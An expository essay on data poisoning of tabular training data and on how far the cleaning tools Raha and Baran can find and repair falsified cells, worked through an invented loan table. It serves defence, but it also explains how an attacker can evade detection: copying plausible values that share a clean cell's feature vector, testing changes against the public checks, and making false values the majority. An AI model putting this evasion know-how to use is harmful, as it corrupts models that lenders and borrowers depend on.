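# Data cleaning tools as a defence against poisoned training tables

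## Falsified values in training tables: repairing cells or removing rows

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone alters or adds to a machine learning model's training data so that the trained model fails in a way the attacker wants. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, dates the first known attack of this kind to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Researchers have since poisoned spam filters, malware detectors, image classifiers, and models trained on tables in health care and finance.

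Tables contained wrong values long before anyone attacked them, and database researchers have built many tools to find and fix these errors. Mahdavi and Abedjan (2021), in *Semi-Supervised Data Cleaning with Raha and Baran*, combined two of these tools, the detector Raha and the corrector Baran, into a pipeline that needs a person to annotate only about 20 rows. A tool that finds a mistyped income might also find one that somebody changed on purpose. Instead of repairing values, security researchers have mostly deleted whole rows that look suspicious before training.

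### Cells, rows and errors

The table below is an invented example. A lender wants to train a model that predicts from the first four columns whether a borrower will default on a loan.

| Row | Postal area | City | Job | Income | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LS6 | Leeds | Nurse | 46,000 | No |
| 2 | LS6 | Leeds | Nurse | 31,000 | Yes |
| 3 | LS6 | Leeds | Driver | 27,000 | No |
| 4 | YO10 | York | Teacher | 41,000 | No |
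| 5 | YO10 | York | Driver | 29,000 | No |
| 6 | YO10 | York | Clerk | 24,000 | Yes |
| 7 | HU5 | Hull | Teacher | 38,000 | No |
| 8 | HU5 | Hull | Clerk | 22,000 | Yes |

Each row, or "tuple" in database research, records one borrower. A cell is the value in one row and one column, so eight rows and five columns make forty cells. The column the model has to predict, here Default, holds the labels.

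In *Raha*, Mahdavi, Abedjan and colleagues (2019) define a data error as any cell *d*[*i*, *j*], in row *i* and column *j* of a table, that differs from *d\**[*i*, *j*], the same cell in a fully correct version of the table. The definition does not depend on how the difference arose, so it covers a fraudster's edit as well as a clerk's slip. This is the main reason to expect cleaning tools to help at all against poisoning.

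Error detection means deciding which cells are wrong, and error correction means proposing the true value for each flagged cell. A repair combines both steps and keeps the row in the table.

In practice nobody has the correct values, so a detector has to look for signs of error. *A Catalog of Data Errors* (Bhadauria, Harmouch and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes errors from error indicators, which hint at an error but need judgement. An unusually high number is one such indicator. Another is a violation of a functional dependency, a rule by which one column's value determines another's. In the loan table, the postal area determines the city, so YO10 must appear with York. The catalogue also distinguishes invalid values, such as a negative salary, from values that are valid but incorrect, such as a salary of 10,000 for somebody who earns 54,000. Valid but incorrect values are much harder to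 catch because each looks normal on its own, so a careful attacker will presumably prefer them.

### What an attacker can change

Suppose somebody with write access to the lender's records changes the income in row 8. The true figure exists, and the other four cells of the row are still right. Restoring that figure would return the table to its earlier state, so repair can in principle undo this kind of attack.

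Rows that an attacker has added should be deleted rather than repaired. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) studied such attacks on linear regression, with loan data among their datasets. Their attacker chooses every value in the new row, including the number that the model should learn to predict, within the range of the genuine data. A correction tool could make an added loan record look more ordinary, but it couldn't recover the true values, because the record describes no real borrower.

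Label flipping changes a value in the outcome column, for instance Default from No to Yes. If the attacker flips the label of an existing row, cell repair could in principle restore it, because the label is a cell with a true value. NIST also uses the term for inserted rows with wrong labels, against which cell repair is useless.

Some attacks fall between these cases. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) tests an attack that overwrites an entire existing row with a copy of another record and a wrong label. The original record was real, but it might not survive in any of the row's cells, so a corrector that works from the rest of the row would have no original values to use. Repair therefore requires most of the row to be intact, as well as a true value to restore.

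### What the attacker wants

The crudest aim of a poisoning attack is to make the model worse for everybody. NIST calls this an availability attack, because a model that errs often enough is useless. In a case study, Jagielski and colleagues poisoned a model that sets doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Their strongest type of attack changed the dose for 75% of patients, by 93.49% on average. Ordinary monitoring of a model's accuracy usually reveals damage on that scale.

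A targeted attack seeks a wrong prediction for one or a few chosen cases. For example, a loan applicant who should be refused may want the model to approve them without changing its other predictions. Alparslan tested this kind of attack on 30 public tables, each cut down to at most 2,400 training rows, by overwriting one training row with an exact copy of the target case under the wrong label. Among targets that the model had predicted correctly before the attack, this flipped the prediction for 98.7% in a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees), 52% in CatBoost (which builds its trees one after another) and 1.8% in logistic regression, a linear model. The same copy with the correct label flipped no predictions in any of these models, so the false label caused the flips.

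The experiment also covered two tabular foundation models, which take a labelled table as input when they predict and need no training on it. One poisoned row flipped 53% of the attacked predictions in one model and 65% in the other. Yet the models' average AUC (a score for how well they rank cases, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) moved by no more than 0.001 on the remaining test rows, so monitoring overall accuracy would not have revealed the attack. As Alparslan points out, however, the copies are easy to find with a simple search for duplicates of the target case. The figures therefore show how little false data a targeted attack needs, but they don't measure how well an attack can be hidden.

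A backdoor is a hidden association between a trigger value and a wrong answer. For example, an attacker might change the incomes of several borrowers who repaid so that they all end in 77. If the model learns the pattern, a later applicant who states an income ending in 77 has a better chance of approval. According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the inputs at the time of use, because the attacker has to insert the trigger in both. The attacker can then influence the model's answer for every input that contains the trigger. Testing the model on clean data doesn't reveal the backdoor because the trigger never occurs in that data.

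### What the defender knows

*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) describes the defender's position for image data, and the description also applies to tables. The defender sees only the altered training set and a small set of examples that an expert has verified. The defender does not know how many examples the attacker changed, which ones, by what method, or which prediction the attacker is targeting.

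A cleaning tool's verified examples are rows that a person has checked cell by cell, and the number of these rows is the labelling budget. Mahdavi and colleagues allowed at most 20 rows per table in the comparisons for which they claim the best results. That is a modest amount of work, but it assumes that the person can tell correct values from false ones. Han and colleagues cite an inspection in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images when the attacker had altered the picture but not its label. A loan clerk with an applicant's payslip is better placed than those annotators, but the payslip is not in the table. The person has to check the rows against some outside record, or they will accept the same plausible false values that the tool accepts.

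### Three falsified cells

Here is the loan table again after an attacker has changed three cells, set in bold.

| Row | Postal area | City | Job | Income | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LS6 | Leeds | Nurse | 46,000 | No |
| 2 | LS6 | Leeds | Nurse | **46,000** (c) | Yes |
| 3 | LS6 | Leeds | Driver | 27,000 | No |
| 4 | YO10 | York | Teacher | 41,000 | No |
| 5 | YO10 | **Hull** (b) | Driver | 29,000 | No |
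| 6 | YO10 | York | Clerk | 24,000 | Yes |
| 7 | HU5 | Hull | Teacher | 38,000 | No |
| 8 | HU5 | Hull | Clerk | **220,000** (a) | Yes |

(a) The attacker multiplied the clerk's income by ten, from 22,000 to 220,000. The next highest income in the table is 46,000, so the false value stands out.

(b) Row 5 now pairs YO10 with Hull, which contradicts rows 4 and 6, where YO10 is paired with York. Bhadauria and colleagues note that a single wrong value is enough to breach a functional dependency, but that the breach is visible only across several rows. The breach also doesn't show which cell is wrong. Changing Hull to York or YO10 to HU5 would make row 5 consistent, but only the first change would restore the true value.

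(c) The attacker copied the 46,000 income from row 1 into row 2, replacing the original 31,000. Row 1 is clean and has the same area, city and job as row 2. The new value is the real income of a Leeds nurse in the table, and it breaks no rule.

In the clean table, the three borrowers who defaulted earned 25,667 on average and the five who repaid earned 36,200. After the attack, the defaulters' average is 96,667, and a model could learn that high incomes go with default. Most of the increase comes from the tenfold income. The copied income is much harder to notice, but on its own it would still raise the defaulters' average to 30,667, removing almost half of the gap that a model might learn from.

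The example has a larger share of poisoned rows than most attacks in the literature. Its three falsified cells make up 7.5% of the table's cells but fall in 37.5% of its rows. Jagielski and colleagues report that earlier work rarely let the attacker control more than 20% of the training set.

Suppose a detector flags four cells in the altered table: the tenfold income, the contradictory city, the (correct) postal area beside that city, and the teacher's correct income in row 4. Precision is the share of flagged cells that are wrong, here 2 of 4, or 0.5. Recall is the share of wrong cells that the detector flags, here 2 of 3, or 0.67. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two,

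F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which comes to 0.57. Plain accuracy would be a poor guide, since a detector that flags nothing at all is right about 37 of the 40 cells. F1 has a weakness of its own when there is an attacker, because it counts every cell alike. Had the detector missed the tenfold income and caught the copied one, its score would be the same and the damage to the model very different.

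### Repair or removal

The lender can repair suspicious cells or remove the rows that contain them. Removing rows before training is called sanitisation in the security literature. According to NIST, these methods stem from the observation that poisoned examples typically differ from the rest. One early method leaves out any example that lowers the model's accuracy when added. Jagielski and colleagues propose repeatedly fitting a regression and dropping the points furthest from its predictions.

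In *Data Cleaning for Accurate, Fair, and Robust Models*, Tae, Roh and colleagues (2019) compare removing a row with repairing a cell, using a small income table in which a woman named Sally is 300 years old. The age may be a typing error or an attack, and one can delete Sally's row or replace her age with a reasonable one. They regard sanitisation as an "extreme version" of data cleaning. To tell an attack from an honest mistake, they suggest looking at how sharply the model's accuracy changes. That test may work when the attacker wants general damage, but it is doubtful for targeted attacks, given the tiny change in overall performance that Alparslan measured.

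Repair preserves more true data than removal does. If the lender deletes rows 2, 5 and 8, it loses fifteen cells, twelve of them true. It also loses two of the three defaults, leaving one default in five rows where the clean table had three in eight. The false values would be gone, but the training data would under-represent defaults. Repair would change only the three false cells. Its advantage grows with the width of the table. If a record has a hundred columns and one false value, removing it discards 99 good values. Han and colleagues make the amount of discarded data one of their three requirements for a defence, along with the failure of the attack and an accuracy close to that of a model trained on clean data, and they observe that the three conflict with each other.

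Repair is also harder than removal, because the lender must identify the false cell and find its correct value, whereas to remove a row it only has to suspect it. Removing a clean row by mistake loses information, but "correcting" one introduces a false value. In row 5, a corrector might change the wrong cell and move a York driver to a Hull postal area. The row would then satisfy the functional dependency but contain two false values instead of one.

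Repairing cells and removing rows both depend on detecting the falsified data. The copied income is very hard to detect, and attackers can also build whole rows that pass the filters used for removal. An attacker who knows which tool the lender uses is likely to choose values like these. The evidence therefore has to show how many deliberately falsified cells a cleaning tool can find and restore when it has only the altered table and a few checked rows, and whether a model trained on the repaired table performs better than one trained with the suspicious rows removed.

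## How Raha finds suspect cells and Baran corrects them

Raha and Baran both start from a large collection of crude methods, many of them unreliable, and use a few rows that a person has checked to learn which methods to trust in which column. In the notes to their code, a free Python package called raha, Mahdavi and colleagues explain that a large collection raises the share of errors the tool could catch, and the learning step then keeps precision high. Older cleaning tools left the choice of methods to the user, who had to write rules and set thresholds for every new table.

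### The checks that Raha runs

A check in Raha is one detection method with one fixed setting. It gives each cell a 1 if it flags an error and a 0 otherwise. Mahdavi and colleagues generate the checks automatically from four families of methods.

Outlier checks compare a value with the rest of its column. Histogram checks look for rare values: they compute the share of the column's cells that hold the same value and mark the cell if this share is below a threshold. Raha runs nine of them, with thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. Gaussian checks apply to numbers and mark a cell when

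|*d*[*i*, *j*] − μ| / σ > θ,

where μ is the mean of the column, σ its standard deviation and θ one of nine thresholds between 1 and 3.

Raha also creates pattern checks, one for each character that occurs in a column, which mark every cell containing that character. Most of these checks are useless by themselves, since a 4 in an income doesn't suggest an error. But in a column where dates should be written with full stops, the check for hyphens marks exactly the dates in the wrong format.

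Rule checks look for broken functional dependencies. Raha has no list of the real dependencies, so it tests every ordered pair of columns as if the first determined the second. The loan table has five columns, which gives 5 × 4 = 20 rules, including the implausible rule that a borrower's job determines their income. If two rows agree in the first column and differ in the second, the check marks the cells in both columns for every row with that first-column value. Raha leaves out rules in which several columns together determine another because there would be too many.

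Knowledge-base checks compare the table with outside facts. Raha makes one check from each of the 2,064 relationships in DBpedia, a database of facts drawn from Wikipedia. If two columns match a relationship such as "is the capital of", the check flags the cells that contradict it, such as those in a row pairing Berlin with France.

For a table of flight times with seven columns, Mahdavi and Abedjan count 4,174 checks, and running them takes up most of Raha's time. A user with previously cleaned tables can let Raha skip the less promising checks. Raha then compares each new column with the old ones, multiplies the similarity by the F1 that a check achieved on the old column, and keeps the checks with the highest scores. This makes Raha more than ten times faster. However, a lender who fears tampering has a reason to leave this option off, because the filter favours checks that caught earlier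 errors, and an attacker may introduce different ones.

### From verdicts to flagged cells

Raha stores the results for each cell in a feature vector, v(*d*[*i*, *j*]), with a 1 or a 0 for each check. It then drops any check that gives the same result for every cell in the column, because that check can't be used to distinguish between cells.

Raha compares cells by their vectors, since the same checks have reacted in the same way to cells with similar vectors. It doesn't count the verdicts as votes, because the collection has so many poor checks that a cell with many 1s may be correct. Mahdavi and colleagues illustrate the comparison with a small table of Tolkien's lords and their kingdoms, which gives Théoden the Shire instead of Rohan. The Shire is a real place in the books, and its vector of eight verdicts differs from that of a correct entry, Mordor, only in the verdict of a knowledge-base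 check, which flags the Shire because Théoden doesn't rule it. The same check also flags the table's empty cells. Once a person has labelled one correct kingdom as clean and one empty cell as wrong, the classifier predicts that the Shire is wrong too.

Raha clusters the cells in each column separately. It starts with each distinct cell in its own group and keeps merging the two groups with the most similar vectors until *k* groups remain. It measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they share no 1s.

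Labelling happens in rounds. In the first round, *k* is 2. Raha clusters every column, draws one row, and shows it to a person, who marks each of its cells as clean or wrong. It then raises *k* by one and repeats the process until the labelling budget is used up. Raha presents whole rows because a person usually has to read the whole row to judge one of its cells. The probability of drawing row *t* is

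P(*t*) = exp(Σ exp(−N_c)) / Σ′ exp(Σ exp(−N_c)),

where the inner sums run over the cells *c* of a row, N_c is the number of labelled cells in the cluster of cell *c*, and Σ′ adds up the same expression for all the rows in the table. A cell in a cluster without labels contributes exp(0) = 1 to its row's score, and a cell in a cluster with one label contributes only exp(−1) = 0.37. In a table with five columns, a row whose cells all lie in unlabelled clusters is therefore about 24 times as likely to come up as a row whose cells all lie in clusters with one label each.

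This rule directs the person to kinds of cell that they haven't yet seen. An odd false value tends to form a small cluster of its own, which the person soon labels, but a false value that looks like everything else gets no such priority. If 20 rows were drawn with equal probability from a table of 50,000, any particular row would have a 1 in 2,500 chance of being included.

After the last round, Raha copies each label to the other cells in the same cluster. If a cluster contains contradictory labels, Raha can either skip it or copy the majority label, which works better when the person labelling sometimes makes mistakes. Mahdavi and colleagues observed that a column typically split into several small clusters, each entirely clean or entirely wrong, and one large cluster that contained both. Plausible false values presumably end up in the large cluster, and if most of the labels there are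 "clean", the majority method will label those values clean too.

Finally, Raha trains one classifier for each column on the labelled cells, including those with copied labels, and uses it to classify the remaining cells as clean or erroneous. The default is gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each classifier uses only its own column's vectors, but these include information about relations between columns from the rule and knowledge-base checks.

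### Raha on the loan table

The loan table contains three falsified cells: the tenfold income in row 8 (a), the false city in row 5 (b) and the copied income in row 2 (c). For the calculations below, suppose that the knowledge base has no relationship that fits the table.

With the false income of 220,000 included, the column has a mean of 58,875 and a standard deviation of 61,413. The false income is 2.62 standard deviations above the mean, so seven of the nine Gaussian checks, those with thresholds up to 2.5, mark it. They mark no other income. All the checks except these seven would have given the same results if row 8 still held the true 22,000. For example, the character checks test only which digits occur, and both numbers consist of twos and zeros.

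The false income also makes other unusual values harder to detect, because it inflates the mean and the standard deviation. In the clean table, the nurse's 46,000 in row 1 is 1.72 standard deviations above the mean, enough for four Gaussian checks to mark it. After the attack, the distance is 0.21. The inflated standard deviation also makes the false income itself harder to detect. In a column of eight numbers, no value can be more than 2.65 standard deviations from the mean, so the checks with thresholds of 2.7 and 3 can never mark anything. This matters less in a long column, but an attacker can produce the same effect there by falsifying many incomes at once.

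The false city in row 5 breaks two rules. YO10 now appears with both York and Hull, so the check for "postal area determines city" marks the cities in rows 4, 5 and 6. Hull appears with both YO10 and HU5, so the check for "city determines postal area" marks the cities in rows 5, 7 and 8. Row 5 is the only row that both checks mark, but they mark its postal area as well as its city, so it is still unclear which of the two cells is wrong.

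The other checks on the city column do not help. After the attack, York occurs only twice and Hull three times, so a histogram check with a threshold of 0.3 marks the two remaining Yorks, which are correct. The character checks group cells by spelling and outnumber the rule checks, so the false Hull shares a cluster with the two true Hulls when *k* is 2, 3 or 4. It gets its own cluster only when *k* reaches 5.

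The table below compares the verdicts on the copied income in row 2 with those on the clean income in row 1, which the attacker copied, and those on the tenfold income in row 8.

| Check on the income column | Row 1: 46,000 (clean) | Row 2: 46,000 (c) | Row 8: 220,000 (a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of column below 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of column below 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Share of column below 0.3 to 0.9 (seven checks) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
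| More than 1 to 2.5 standard deviations from mean (seven checks) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| More than 2.7 or 3 standard deviations from mean (two checks) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Contains 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Contains 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Contains 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Contains 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Contains 1, 3, 7, 8 or 9 (five checks) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Postal area determines income | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| City determines income | 1 | 1 | 1 |
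| Job determines income | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Default determines income | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Income determines default | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Income determines postal area, city or job (three checks) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Knowledge-base checks | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two incomes of 46,000 have identical vectors. Outlier and character checks always treat equal values in a column alike, and so does any rule with that column on its left-hand side. Only a rule with income on its right-hand side could separate the two cells, and only if their rows differ in another column. Rows 1 and 2 differ only in Default. The check for "default determines income" marks both cells, because incomes vary both among borrowers who defaulted and among those who repaid.

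The copy leaves one trace, which is that an income of 46,000 now occurs with both outcomes. The check for "income determines default" therefore marks both cells, which doesn't help to tell the true value from the false one. Otherwise, the copied value fits the table better than the true one. If row 2 held 31,000, two nurses would have different incomes, and both the check for "job determines income" and the histogram check with a threshold of 0.2 would mark them.

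Suppose Raha draws rows 8, 5, 1 and 4 for the person to check. Using payslips and addresses, the person marks the income in row 8 and the city in row 5 as wrong, and every other cell in those rows as clean. In the last round each column has five clusters. The two cells marked wrong are each alone in their cluster, so their labels don't spread to any other cell. The person correctly labels the income of 46,000 in row 1 as clean, but Raha copies that label to the only other cell in its cluster, the false income in row 2. The lender's table now has flags on two of the three falsified cells, and the third counts as clean.

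Sampling a different row would not have solved the problem. If the person had checked row 2 instead of row 1, they would have marked 46,000 as wrong, and Raha would have copied that label to the true income in row 1. If they had checked both, the cluster would contain one label of each kind, and the classifier would have two identical vectors with opposite labels. Raha would keep the person's labels for those two rows, but could not use them to detect other copied incomes.

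In this run the person found both flagged cells by hand, which is unavoidable when they check half of a tiny table. Raha could save a lot of work on the lender's full records. If other rows also contain tenfold incomes, the Gaussian checks mark those too, so labelling one of them could be enough to flag them all. But if none of the checked rows contains a false income, the classifier for that column has only clean examples and cannot learn that a Gaussian mark signals an error. Mahdavi and colleagues saw this dependence in the table of flight times, where Raha's F1 on a column rose sharply whenever a checked row contained a new type of error.

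### How Baran chooses a correction

Mahdavi and Abedjan published Baran, the correction system, in 2020, a year after Raha. In principle, the right value for a flagged cell could be any string, so Baran narrows the choice with simple correctors that suggest candidates from three contexts: the wrong value itself, the other values in its row, and the other values in its column.

Value-based correctors fix a cell by transforming its erroneous value. They learn corrections from examples, and each correction applies either to one exact string, such as replacing "Holland" with "Netherlands", or to a pattern. A corrector trained on the change from 16/11/1990 to 16.11.1990 can make the same change to any date with the same arrangement of digits and slashes.

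Vicinity-based correctors use the rest of the row. Like Raha's rule checks, they pair each column with every other column. If a city is wrong and the postal area is YO10, one of these correctors proposes the clean cities that occur with YO10 elsewhere in the table.

Domain-based correctors ignore the row and propose clean values from the same column, with more confidence in frequent values than in rare ones.

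For each pair of a wrong value *e* and a candidate *c*, Baran records how confident every corrector is in that replacement:

v(*e*, *c*) = [P(*c* | *e*, *m*) for every corrector *m*].

Baran's vector for each candidate correction is the counterpart of Raha's feature vector, but it holds confidences between 0 and 1 instead of yes-or-no flags. Baran trains one classifier per column to predict from these vectors which candidate is correct. A candidate that many correctors agree on is more likely to be right, but the classifier can also learn that some correctors are more reliable than others in a particular column.

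A person supplies Baran's training examples by ticking the wrong cells in a row and typing the right value next to each. Baran can select the rows itself, but in the joint pipeline it uses the rows already checked for Raha. Baran updates its correctors with every typed correction, so a change made once becomes a candidate correction for other cells.

Baran can also learn from corrections that people have made in other data. Mahdavi and Abedjan collected millions of candidate corrections from the revision history of Wikipedia, where editors often replace one string with another. This pretraining lets Baran propose values that don't occur in the table and make common corrections, such as "US" to "United States", without help from the user. In one example, three correctors suggest changing "7:45pm" to "7:45 p.m.". The one with the highest confidence has learned to insert a space and full stops,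 and the Wikipedia data contain 3 exact matches for this correction and 142 with a similar pattern. The model that comes with the code is only a sample, and Mahdavi and colleagues warn users not to rely on it for experiments. Pretraining also helps mainly with errors of form or common naming, because Wikipedia's revisions don't cover private details such as a particular clerk's income.

### Baran on the loan table

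Baran has nothing to propose for cells that a person has already corrected, so suppose that cells (a) and (b) are in rows nobody checked and that Raha's classifiers have flagged them. For simplicity, each confidence below is a share of the matching cells that carry no flag.

The table's candidates for replacing the false city in row 5 are York and Leeds. The postal area gives York a confidence of 1, because the other two rows with YO10 both have York. The job gives Leeds a confidence of 1, because the only other driver lives there. Among the other borrowers who repaid, half live in Leeds and a quarter in York. Leeds also appears in three of the column's seven unflagged cells, and York in two. A simple sum of these confidences would favour Leeds, by 1.93 to 1.54.

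Baran therefore needs examples to choose the correct city. If the person has corrected a few wrong cities in other rows of the lender's records, the classifier can learn that the postal area predicts the city and that the job doesn't. It would then choose York, the true value. If Raha had flagged the postal area instead, Baran would similarly replace YO10 with HU5, because both unflagged rows with Hull have that code.

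The tenfold income is easy for Raha to notice but hard for Baran to correct. The table shows the candidates for row 8.

| Corrector | 24,000 | 38,000 | 46,000 | 22,000 (true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postal area is HU5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| City is Hull | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Job is Clerk | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Default is Yes | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Frequency in column | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0 |

The true income gets no support because it no longer occurs in the table, and vicinity-based and domain-based correctors can only propose values found in the column. This restriction is much more severe for incomes and other numbers that are often unique to one row than for cities or jobs, which repeat.

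A value-based corrector could still recover the 22,000. If the person has corrected another tenfold income, say 290,000 to 29,000, the corrector might learn to delete a zero from six-digit numbers, and the true value would become a candidate. This works only if the attacker used the same transformation more than once and the false value still contains enough of the original. If the attacker had replaced 22,000 with 187,300, the corrector could not derive the original from the false value.

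Without such an example, Baran would probably choose 38,000 or 24,000, both of which look reasonable. With 24,000 in row 8 and the copied income still in row 2, the borrowers who defaulted earn 31,333 on average and those who repaid earn 36,200. With 38,000, the defaulters' average is 36,000, which leaves almost no difference for a model to learn from. The difference was more than 10,000 in the clean table, so a repair can remove an absurd value and still leave much of the damage.

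The copied income in row 2 never reaches Baran because Raha doesn't flag it. Even if Raha did, the income would be difficult to correct. The only other nurse earns 46,000, as does one of the other two borrowers in LS6, so the best-supported candidate would be the value Baran is supposed to replace. The true 31,000 no longer occurs in the table and no transformation of 46,000 produces it, so only a person with the payslip can restore it.

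### What both tools assume

The run on the loan table depends on four assumptions. Ordinary errors often satisfy them, but an attacker has some control over each.

1. Errors leave traces. Raha can flag a false cell only if at least one check treats it differently from clean cells, and Baran can restore it only if something in the table, the person's examples or the pretraining data points to the true value. Mahdavi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee how many checks or labels are enough, and that their shortcuts exclude some potentially useful checks, such as rules that take account of time. A clerk who mistypes a number doesn't choose which traces to leave. An attacker with a copy of the table can install the same public code and test a planned change against the checks before making it.

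2. Similar cells share a status. Raha copies labels within a cluster because it assumes that cells with similar vectors are either all clean or all wrong. When this fails, even a correct label can mislead the classifier. In the table of flight times, a person marked an arrival time of 11:22 a.m. as wrong, and the classifier began to flag correct times in the same format. It recovered after a few more clean examples, because a rule check separated the false time from the true ones. The two incomes of 46,000 have no such check to separate them, so more labels wouldn't help.

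3. Most of the table is right. Baran depends on this more heavily than Raha. Two of the tables on which Mahdavi and colleagues tested Raha contained columns in which every value was wrong, and Raha could still flag the affected rows, because it learns from the person's labels and not from what is common. Baran's vicinity-based and domain-based correctors take their candidates from unflagged cells and trust the frequent ones more. If the attacker had changed York to Hull in two of the three YO10 rows and Raha had missed both, the evidence from the postal area would favour Hull, even for a borrower from York.

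4. The person who labels the rows knows the true values. Mahdavi and colleagues give the example of a departure time of 2:03 p.m., which looks fine and is wrong. They also tested Raha with up to 10% wrong labels, spread at random, and its performance fell slightly on most tables, though they don't consider it robust on all of them. Random mistakes are a fairly gentle test. The mistakes of a person without payslips would fall mainly on the falsified cells, and Raha would copy the label "clean" to other cells like them.

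## What theory says about which falsified values can be found and repaired

Raha missed the copied income in row 2 of the loan table because that cell had the same feature vector as a clean one. Some limits of this kind apply only to tools built like Raha and Baran, while others apply to any method that works from the table alone.

### False values that imitate clean ones

The argument against detection has two premises. The first is that Raha, by design, classifies an unchecked cell using only the cell's vector. Two cells in the same column with equal vectors therefore get the same classification, unless a person has checked one of them.

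The second premise is that an attacker can find a false value that gives its cell the vector of a clean cell. How easy this is depends on the column. A copied income is easy to hide because only checks that use the rest of the row could distinguish it from the original, and they rarely do. In a large table, nearly every city and every job has borrowers with different incomes, so the check for "city determines income" marks the whole column, and Raha drops such checks. A false city is harder to hide because it clashes with the postal area, which the attacker would have to falsify too.

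If both premises hold, Raha has to flag all the cells with a given vector or none. Suppose an attacker copies the income 46,000 into 50 of a lender's 50,000 records, and these cells have the same vector as the income cells of 450 other borrowers who really earn that amount. If Raha flags none of the 500 cells, it misses the whole attack. If it flags them all, its precision on these cells is 0.1, and it passes 450 true incomes to Baran for correction. Flagging a random half of the cells would catch about half the false incomes and half the true ones, so the precision would still be about 0.1.

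Better checks would weaken the second premise. For example, Raha leaves out rules in which several columns together determine another, and such a rule might separate two cells that get the same results from the existing checks. But some false values would survive any set of checks. Suppose two lenders hold identical tables that list a Leeds nurse in row 2 as earning 46,000. The figure is true for the first lender, but the second lender's nurse earns 31,000 and an attacker has changed the entry. Any detector that uses only the table must give the same answer for both lenders, so it will be wrong about one of them. If attacks are rare, it is sensible to assume that a plausible value is true, and an attacker can exploit that assumption.

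Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) make a parallel argument about images in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. Models trained on these pictures were more likely to answer "cat" when a new picture contained a hat. Hats already occur in the collection, though rarely, so a planted hat is one more example of a natural feature. An attacker may not even need to alter the training data, because adding a tennis ball to a new photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet model answer "tennis ball".

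Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence against backdoors must assume something about the clean data or the attack, and that an attacker can target that assumption. For example, some defences assume that poisoned examples are separable from clean ones in a neural network's internal representation, and attackers who knew this have built poisoned examples that aren't. Raha similarly assumes that errors leave traces.

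Khaddaj and colleagues consider backdoor detection ill-defined without assumptions, since a planted hat and a natural one in their image examples can have the same effect on the model. Tables differ because a borrower has a true income, so whether the recorded income is false is a well-defined question. The table doesn't contain the true income, but a payslip might.

A detector could also examine what the model learns from the table. Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the backdoor trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define a feature's strength as how much the model's average output on examples with that feature changes when the training set contains one more such example. To illustrate the definition, they planted a small red square in 1% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the altered dataset. This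 approach suits attacks that teach the model a strong new association. The copied income only weakens an existing association between low income and default, so it would probably not be the strongest feature.

### Whether a person's labels help

An obvious reply is that Raha doesn't rely on its checks alone, since a person labels up to 20 rows and can use outside knowledge. This helps only if an attacked row is among them. If an attacker has falsified a share *p* of the rows and the 20 rows are a random sample, the chance that it contains at least one attacked row is

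1 − (1 − *p*)^20.

This is 18% when *p* is 1% and 46% when *p* is 3%.

Raha is more likely to select rows whose cells belong to clusters with few labels, rather than sampling uniformly at random. Each cell adds between 0 and 1 to the exponent of its row's score, so one unusual cell can multiply the row's odds of selection by at most e, or about 2.7. The table below applies that maximum to all 20 draws, assuming that the attacked rows otherwise resemble the rest.

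| Share of rows attacked | Chance with 20 random rows | Chance with Raha, at most | Random rows needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 5% | 2,995 |
| 1% | 18% | 42% | 299 |
| 3% | 46% | 80% | 99 |
| 10% | 88% | over 99% | 29 |

The real figures must be lower than these maximums. Before anyone has labelled a row, all rows have the same score, so the first draw is random. The full factor of 2.7 also requires the false cell to be in an unlabelled cluster while the clean cells of its column are in clusters with many labels. An income multiplied by ten might come close to that factor after a few rounds. A false value that resembles clean ones gets no such increase in its chance of being drawn, because it shares their cluster. Mahdavi and colleagues found that most columns had one large mixed cluster, and a large cluster tends to collect labels early. The chance of drawing a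 copied income therefore stays near the random figure, or falls a little below it when other rows contain odd but correct values.

Even if the lender happens to pick a false income to label, this helps little against imitation, because the lender can't use that label to tell other copied incomes from clean cells with the same vector. If 1% of 50,000 rows were attacked, the lender would have found one of the 500 false incomes.

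The person must also recognise the false value. If they do so only with probability *s*, the chance of a useful label falls to 1 − (1 − *sp*)^20. With *s* at one half and 1% of rows attacked, the chance under random sampling is about 10% instead of 18%. Baran also needs the true value. Outside records would help with both, but if the lender had complete and reliable digital payslips, it could compare every income directly and would hardly need Raha for that column. The tools are most useful when the true values exist but take a lot of work to look up.

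### When false values become the majority

Baran learns from the table it is cleaning, so enough consistent false values can outweigh the true ones. The number an attacker needs depends on how many Raha detects.

Suppose *g* borrowers live in one postal area and the attacker changes the city of *a* of them to the same false city. Raha flags a share *r* of the false cities and none of the true ones. Baran's corrector for the postal area weighs candidates by their share of the unflagged cells, so it favours the false city when

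*a*(1 − *r*) > *g* − *a*, or equivalently *a*/*g* > 1/(2 − *r*).

The more false cities Raha catches, the more of the group the attacker needs to change. If Raha misses them all, the attacker needs to change just over half of the group. If it catches half of them, the attacker needs to change more than two thirds, and if it catches 90%, about 91%.

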